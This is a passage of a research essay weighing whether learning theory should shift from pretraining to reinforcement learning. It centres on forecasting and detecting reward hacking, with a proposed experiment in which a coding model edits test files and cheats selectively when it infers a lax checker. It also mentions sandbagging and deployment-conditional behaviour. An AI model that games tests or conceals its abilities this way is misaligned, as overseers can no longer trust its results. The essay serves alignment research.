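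How often a model hacked before training did not determine when hacking set in. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the threshold. The order of the problems mattered a lot. With orders chosen using the simulator, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with standard orders.

The simulator needs earlier runs with the same flaw and a detector that recognises the hack. Developers can't use it to anticipate an exploit that nobody has seen. A theory that predicted such exploits would be useful even if it was less accurate about when they would appear.

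Some warning signs of reward hacking are also easy to measure during a run. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against incomplete tests. Its score on those tests climbed to 0.86, while its score on the full tests peaked at 0.49 and fell to 0.12. At each checkpoint, they asked the model whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it could exploit them. Its answers became more informed before hacking became established, and they predicted later hacking even when the current rate was low. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) identifies hacks from the gradients they produce, and early in training it did better than methods based on the model's activity. A theory-based warning would have to outperform both gradient fingerprints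 and simply asking the model.

### How the 2026 results score

The table applies the six tests to the main results from the two theories, with SimHack for comparison.

| Test | *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (SLT) | Li and colleagues (computational mechanics) | Balcells and colleagues (computational mechanics) | Ehrlich and colleagues (computational mechanics) | Deng and colleagues (neither theory) |
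|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts before the run | Partly | Yes | No RL | No RL | Yes |
| Pretrained language model | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Actions change later inputs | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Beats simple measures | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not tested | Partly |
| Reveals or prevents a hidden safety problem | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Holds across algorithms and seeds | Seeds only | Partly | No RL | No RL | Seeds only |

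Li and colleagues made the strongest advance prediction from either theory, fixing their predictions before each batch of runs. With a KL penalty, the small transformers' decisions depended on the unrewarded belief as much as the theory predicted, to within 0.01. The work scores "partly" on the last test because, although it used several algorithms and seeds, small transformers and language models behaved differently without the penalty.

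The mouse experiment scores "partly" for prediction because the theory was right about the LLC rising but badly wrong about the timing. It scores "partly" on simple measures because the team didn't compare the LLC with entropy or KL divergence. It also scores "partly" on safety because the LLC estimates from corner-only episodes were very noisy.

Balcells et al. and Ehrlich et al. made precise predictions about a network's internal activity, but neither group trained a model with RL. No result from either theory fully passes more than two tests, and none combines a pretrained language model with actions that affect the model's later inputs.

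### An experiment that could fail

A first attempt to pass all six tests could use a small pretrained model, such as Qwen3-0.6B, and programming problems. The model gets up to five turns per problem to write code, run the problem's tests, read the output and edit files. GRPO trains the model with a reward of 1 if the problem's tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise. The known flaw in this reward is that the model can edit the test file. A second, hidden set of tests checks whether the code works but doesn't affect the reward.

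The researchers would forecast the step at which half of all trajectories exploit the flaw. Any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so they could use the procedure from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That procedure requires both visible shortcut behaviour and a gap between the flawed and true rewards. It tries 12 pairs of thresholds chosen beforehand and takes the most common result.

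To get a forecast from SLT, the researchers need the regret and LLC of policies that training hasn't reached yet. They could fine-tune one copy of the model on honest solutions and another on edited tests, then measure both copies under the flawed reward. Suppose the honest copy passes 60% of the time, the exploiting copy always passes, and the exploiting copy's LLC is higher by 100. Then

n* / log n* = 100 / 0.40 = 250

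and n* is about 1,900. The mouse experiment showed that n isn't simply the number of trajectories, so the researchers would use one exploit to work out how many training steps correspond to n*, then keep that conversion fixed.

The key test would use a second exploit that is more complex but earns the same reward. For example, the model might have to work out from each problem which of several files to edit. If this raises the LLC difference to 200, n* becomes about 4,200, so the switch should come 2.2 times as late.

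A harder exploit will usually also be rarer at the start, and that alone would delay it. In a one-parameter model where only a rare exploit earns any reward, halving its starting frequency roughly doubles the wait. The researchers should therefore adjust the starting models until both exploits appear equally often, say in 1% of trajectories. If only discovery matters, the two should then take over at about the same time. Under SLT, the complex one should still take 2.2 times as long.

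The LLC could also be lower for the exploit than for honest work, since editing one file may be simpler than solving hundreds of different problems. The exploit also has lower regret, so the posterior would then favour it from the start. If the model still behaved honestly for thousands of steps, the formula could not explain the delay. A defender of the theory might appeal to a prior centred on the pretrained model, but would have to specify that prior before the run.

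Computational mechanics has no account of how fast a network learns, so it can't predict when a policy will start exploiting its checker, but it could predict what information an exploiting policy will use. Suppose 30% of problems have a lax checker that accepts edited tests, and the rest have a strict one that rejects them. The lax checker responds quickly 80% of the time and the strict one 20% of the time. The probability that the checker is lax is then 63% after one quick response and 87% after two. If the model can run the tests twice before choosing whether to edit them, and honest solutions pass 60% of the time, its best policy is to edit the tests after two quick responses and submit an honest solution otherwise.

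That policy cheats on 22% of problems but raises the pass rate only from 60% to 66%, which would look like ordinary progress on a reward curve. The researchers could swap the response times in a trajectory while keeping the code the same, as Li and colleagues swapped upper and lower case, and see whether the model's choice to cheat changes. The theory would predict a sharp change in that choice where the probability that the checker is lax passes 60%. The prediction would fail if the model learned to cheat selectively but its choices didn't follow that probability.

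For SLT to succeed, the frozen forecast would have to predict the order in which new exploits appear and the approximate ratio of their onsets. It should also do better than a forecast based on the starting exploit rate, reward, entropy and KL divergence. An error near the 11% that Deng and colleagues achieved would be impressive, and a larger one could still be useful if the theory needed no earlier run with the same exploit. The evidence would count against the theory if onset depended on starting frequency rather than complexity, or if the forecast worked for GRPO but failed for REINFORCE. An LLC that only jumped when cheating began would add little, because researchers can already detect cheating from a log of edited files with less computation.

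Testing two exploits, two starting frequencies and two algorithms, with ten seeds for each combination, would take 80 runs. Deng and colleagues needed roughly 13 GPU-hours for each run of their smaller model, so 80 runs would take about 1,100 GPU-hours, and more with several turns per problem. The LLC estimates are the bigger obstacle. A single estimate for the mouse used more than seven times as many episodes as the whole SimHack dataset has answers. Researchers might have to restrict the measurement to a small adapter, or find an estimator that can reuse old trajectories.

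If the forecast succeeded, the researchers could try using it to prevent the exploit, much as Wang and Murfet steered a network's choice of bracket rule. They would add problems on which honest work and the exploit earn the same reward, chosen to raise the exploit's LLC relative to that of honest work. If the exploit's onset then moved by the predicted amount, the LLC would be much harder to dismiss as a side effect of learning.

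## The arguments for staying, moving or doing both

The experiment proposed above would need modest compute apart from the LLC estimates, but it would occupy people who could otherwise be improving the tools for pretraining. Few people know either theory well enough to do both jobs. Whether they should switch depends on where theory can make progress and where the danger comes from, which may be different places.

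### Staying with pretraining

Researchers seldom argue in print that theory should leave RL alone, but several groups mostly leave it alone in practice. The best reason to do so is that a theory grows when researchers solve problems within its reach, and each solution makes the next problem easier. SLT has developed this way since 2023. Researchers first learned to estimate the LLC, then used the same sampler to measure susceptibilities, then inverted them to choose training data. Each of these methods would have been much harder to develop on data that changed with every update.

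PIRAMID, a research group that applies statistical physics to neural networks, is making a similar bet. Its plans from mid-2026 are to start with models simple enough to analyse exactly, then add, one by one, the difficulties of real networks that current theories can't handle.

RL also starts from a pretrained model. To predict which of that model's behaviors RL will amplify, researchers must first know what those behaviors are, so they need some theory of pretraining even if RL turns out to matter more.

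However, the solvable problems may be the wrong ones. Even with a complete catalogue of a base model's parts, researchers would not know which parts RL will use. Waiting also helps with only some of the obstacles. Better theory of pretraining could settle whether gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian posterior and could reduce the compute the LLC sampler needs, both of which would help with RL. But the free energy formula was badly wrong about when the mouse would leave its first phase. Work on text prediction might explain part of that error, but it can't explain any delay caused by an agent never trying the moves it needs to learn, because a network that predicts text is given the right answer every time.

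### Moving to reinforcement learning

The first argument for moving to RL is about the danger from AI. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued since about 2020 that training on prediction has limits and that powerful AI will need RL. In May 2025 he wrote that he didn't much care whether the language models of the time were aligned, because they weren't capable enough for it to matter. His example of a capable system was one that could think of an original business, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

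Developers cannot collect examples of original plans for a model to imitate, because nobody has tried those plans yet. People still come up with them, and Byrnes thinks the brain does this with a kind of RL that marks each idea as promising or not. If he is right, developers will keep adding RL until they build systems that can do the same, and a theory of prediction will best fit the less dangerous systems.

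One objection is that supervised training could do the same job as RL. Developers could label many examples of behaviour as good or bad, train a model to predict them, and then prompt it for only the good kind. This would be less likely to teach the model to exploit flaws in a scoring system, and pretraining theory would largely cover it. The method still needs a source of good examples, though. Ward, Riechers and Shai used little compute to teach a model to reason by imitation, but the reasoning traces it imitated came from DeepSeek R1, which had learned to reason that way through RL.

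In *Garrett Baker salary to study the development of values of RL agents*, Baker asked for funding on similar grounds. Baker expected RL to again become a large part of AI training and found this much more worrying than a future of mostly supervised learning. Baker also thought that earlier work on how training gives agents their values was sparse, and was either purely theoretical or purely experimental.

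Some academic learning theorists are moving in the same direction for a different reason. TTIC's 2026 workshop for learning theorists, *Learning in an Agentic World*, calls for frameworks that go beyond static prediction, because an agent's decisions affect the data it later receives.

Even if the danger does come from RL, it may not come from the kind of RL that theorists can study now. Byrnes expects a system that judges its own thoughts and keeps learning while it works, as a brain does. GRPO scores finished answers, and the learning stops when training ends, so a theory of GRPO could explain little about that system. Not all the danger comes from RL either, since the ability to reason without writing anything down seems to improve mainly with better prediction.

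### What Kosoy gained and paid by starting from agents

Vanessa Kosoy chose to start from agents years ago, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) sets out to build a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy wants to address the risks from AI systems that model the world and make plans in pursuit of their own goals. Kosoy hopes an aligned AI could protect people from such systems, but it would also have to model the world and plan in pursuit of goals. Kosoy adds that if we fail to understand some aspect of agency, an AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect anyone, and an AI that has it is probably misaligned.

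The agenda starts from AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those produced by simpler programs, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Kosoy is looking for agents that a computer could run and that have a regret bound, which is a limit on the total reward an agent loses while learning. For example, if the total loss over T steps is at most √T, it is at most 100 after 10,000 steps and at most 1,000 after a million, so the limit on the average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The regret in the mouse paper is simpler because it describes one fixed policy and every episode starts afresh.

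Starting from agents raised problems that don't arise in prediction, including what Kosoy calls traps, which are changes that an agent can't undo. Suppose that in one possible world action A leads permanently to a reward of −1 per step and action B to +1, and that in another the rewards are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can do no better than toss a coin. On average, it will for ever get 1 less per step than an agent that knows, so no regret bound is possible. A language model that predicts one token badly still gets to predict the next one, and the mouse gets a new grid, but an agent that deletes a company's only copy of its records can't get them back. Developers can train agents in copies of the real system and reset them after each mistake, so traps matter most after training, when a theory of training is least applicable.

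Kosoy's other example is a terminal with a password. The agent types binary digits, and a wrong password sends it back to the start. If the password has 20 digits, there are about a million possibilities, and an agent that tries them in turn needs about 524,000 attempts on average. Yet the environment has a short description, since 20 bits are enough to specify the password. So if "simple" just means "short to describe", it is impossible to guarantee that agents learn simple environments quickly.

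Pretraining can make the password much easier to guess. An agent whose earlier training lets it guess each digit with 90% accuracy gets the whole password right 12% of the time, so it needs about eight attempts on average. RL on language models works largely because the base model already guesses well, so a regret bound that ignored pretraining would greatly underestimate how fast they learn. Explaining that speed requires both a theory of what the model learns in pretraining and a theory of how an agent learns from its attempts.

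Kosoy's programme gains generality by working at a distance from real networks. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that the programme doesn't focus on deep learning because nobody understands mathematically why it works. The 2023 agenda gives two more reasons for making it a lower priority. Academics already work on it (Kosoy mentions SLT as an interesting approach), and a breakthrough might make AI systems more capable as well as better understood. Kosoy acknowledges that neural networks may already have the preference for simple, workable world models that the programme is trying to define. In that case, work like SLT could reach part of the same goal by starting from real networks.

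The programme has some results, including a regret analysis for simple decision problems in which the agent's hypotheses leave part of the environment unspecified, but it does not predict what a particular GRPO run will do. UK AISI lists a version of this gap as an open problem, asking for guarantees about agents that could run on frontier-scale hardware. Researchers in SLT and computational mechanics would not have to start over if they moved to RL, because they could still use their measuring tools. They would still face the problems of traps and passwords when studying agents that act in the real world.

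### Doing both

Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, comes closest to arguing that theorists shouldn't have to choose between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) describes all the stages of training, from pretraining to RLHF, as a few standard methods applied to different data. On this view, aligning a model means choosing the right data, and a single theory of how data shape a network could cover every stage. As evidence that data matter most, Hoogland says that one architecture trained on two datasets gives completely different models, while different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations.

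That evidence comes from fixed data. In RL, the developer chooses the problems, the reward and the starting model, but the model generates the rest of the training text, so two runs of the same recipe can soon be learning from different text.

A developer's choices can still have a large effect. Deng and colleagues delayed reward hacking considerably by changing the order of the problems. PIRAMID reports an even more striking effect from changing the model's starting point. It used a search without labels to find small weight changes that strongly affect a model's behaviour, and used these to prepare GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, before RL. The model was then trained on a faulty reward that encouraged hacking, yet by the true measure it did about as well as one trained on the correct reward. Finding this effect required studying both stages together. It was shown in only one environment,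 but it is what one would expect if the state of a network before RL determines much of what RL does to it.

A more cautious way of doing both is to change one feature of training at a time. Theorists could go from pretraining to supervised fine-tuning, then to RL with a KL penalty, where both theories still have a known target distribution. They could then remove the penalty, and finally let the model's actions change what it sees next. If a prediction failed at some step, the feature changed at that step would probably be the cause. Li and colleagues have already done part of this by comparing fine-tuning with RL, with and without the penalty.

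The risk is that theorists stop halfway, at penalised, single-answer RL, because the formulas there are so convenient. A programme that went no further would study a more current subject than one that never left pretraining, but it would have the same weakness.

Doing both also takes more people. Kosoy's research group, CORAL, has two researchers, so a second line of work would be a serious sacrifice. Timaeus had about 20 people in spring 2026, and Resolution is larger and well funded. For organisations like these, a lack of people is a weaker reason to choose only one line of work.

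### Short timelines and AI mathematicians

Hoogland defends slow theoretical work with a story about steam engines. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steamboat at Norwich, England, killing ten people. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics, which explained how the engines worked, followed decades later. Hoogland compares safety valves to the guardrails on today's models and pressure tests to evaluations, and expects AI to need its own thermodynamics. The story can also support the opposite conclusion, because the recommendations that could help straight away didn't depend on the theory, and AI safety researchers may not have decades to wait for one, as engineers did.

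Short timelines favour whatever work becomes useful soonest, which may not be work on RL. Suppose a group could produce a usable theory of RL in four years by starting on it now, or in five by working on pretraining first. If there is a 10% chance each year that time runs out, the direct route has a 66% chance of finishing in time and the longer one 59%. If the yearly chance is 40%, the figures fall to 13% and 8%. The direct route's relative advantage is then larger, but both routes will probably finish too late, whereas a tool that was ready in one year would have a 60% chance of being in time. At present, the first useful tool could easily be a method from pretraining, such as using susceptibilities to choose fine-tuning data. The direct route might also take longer than the indirect one, if theorists had to invent tools for RL that they could have developed more easily on fixed data.

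Kosoy told Petillo that dangerous AI was probably still multiple decades away. Progress over the past two years makes that estimate hard to rely on. Kosoy also argued that if governments manage to slow AI down, they will only have gained time, and somebody will need to have a use for it. This argument doesn't depend on when dangerous AI arrives, and it implies that a pause would strengthen the case for every kind of slow theoretical work, including work on the hardest parts of RL.

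AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and this may weaken the case for staying with pretraining. This is an inference that neither Timaeus nor Kosoy draws. If part of the reason for working on pretraining is that the mathematics is easier, that reason matters less as difficult proofs become easier to produce. SLT has several well-defined gaps that an AI system could try to fill, such as a free energy formula for RL with a KL penalty, or one for environments where luck affects the reward. Kosoy's programme might gain even more. In a later note on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy wrote that there were still more open problems ready to work on than competent researchers.

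Proving theorems is only part of what makes RL hard, though. The mouse paper already has a theorem, and more theorems like it won't correct its timing until someone works out what n, the amount of data in the formula, should mean for a network trained by gradient descent. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of a given network. Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is their birthday.

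Timaeus (2026) wrote in a hiring notice that spring that AI assistants already do theoretical calculations, write code and run experiments for the group, and that its main bottleneck has become checking and directing their work. Easy problems may therefore keep some of their value. A researcher can often test an AI system's claim about a small text-prediction model in an afternoon, while testing a claim about when a new exploit will take over could require dozens of RL runs. So AI mathematicians reduce the advantage of easy proofs much more than the advantage of experiments that need little time or compute.

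### What groups and funders have chosen

Timaeus is doing some of both, but most of its stated effort still goes to methods developed for prediction. It had planned to spend 2025 on techniques that could affect current and near-future frontier models. The mouse paper came out in January 2026. In the spring notice, Timaeus said its two main programmes were mapping a network's structure with susceptibilities and steering that structure through the choice of training data. It listed extending SLT to RL under basic research, alongside better sampling methods and links to other theories. The group also works on biases in reward models, which are part of RLHF but are trained on fixed data.

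The projects that Murfet and Hoogland offered in 2026 through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, have a similar balance. They include removing knowledge from a model and predicting how much harmful code in the fine-tuning data it takes to make a model misbehave more widely. None of the listed examples mentions RL.

The models on Timaeus's Hugging Face page suggest that the group was paying more attention to RL by mid-2026. In March it uploaded two versions of the 70-million-parameter Pythia, one labelled as supervised fine-tuning and the other as a reward model, which are the usual ingredients of RLHF. By July it had added models with RL in their names at 410 million and a billion parameters. The group seems to have been working through the stages of post-training on increasingly large models, although the names don't show what it was trying to find out.

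Simplex has stayed closer to prediction. The papers and talks it features on its website are mainly about what networks learn from next-token prediction. The post-training experiments by Li and colleagues show that the belief-state approach can extend beyond prediction, at least for single decisions.

UK AISI funds external alignment research, and its published agenda separates learning theory from RL. The learning theory area covers SLT and Kosoy's programme. One question in this area is whether LLCs measured during pretraining or fine-tuning can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty. Another is whether theories of supervised learning can be extended to RL, where the policy and its data change together. UK AISI knew of no earlier work on that question when it wrote the agenda, but the mouse paper now partly answers it.

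The other area, UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, covers theory and experiments on agents that exploit their rewards, hold back their abilities during training or behave differently once deployed. A proposal to forecast reward hacking from the geometry of a network's weights would belong to both areas, though separating them makes administrative sense.

Funders have put far less money into theory that starts from agents. Kosoy reports in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that CORAL spent about $400,000 in a year, and that its funders included the British research agency ARIA and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Kosoy's request on the funding site Manifund for money to hire a third researcher raised nothing.
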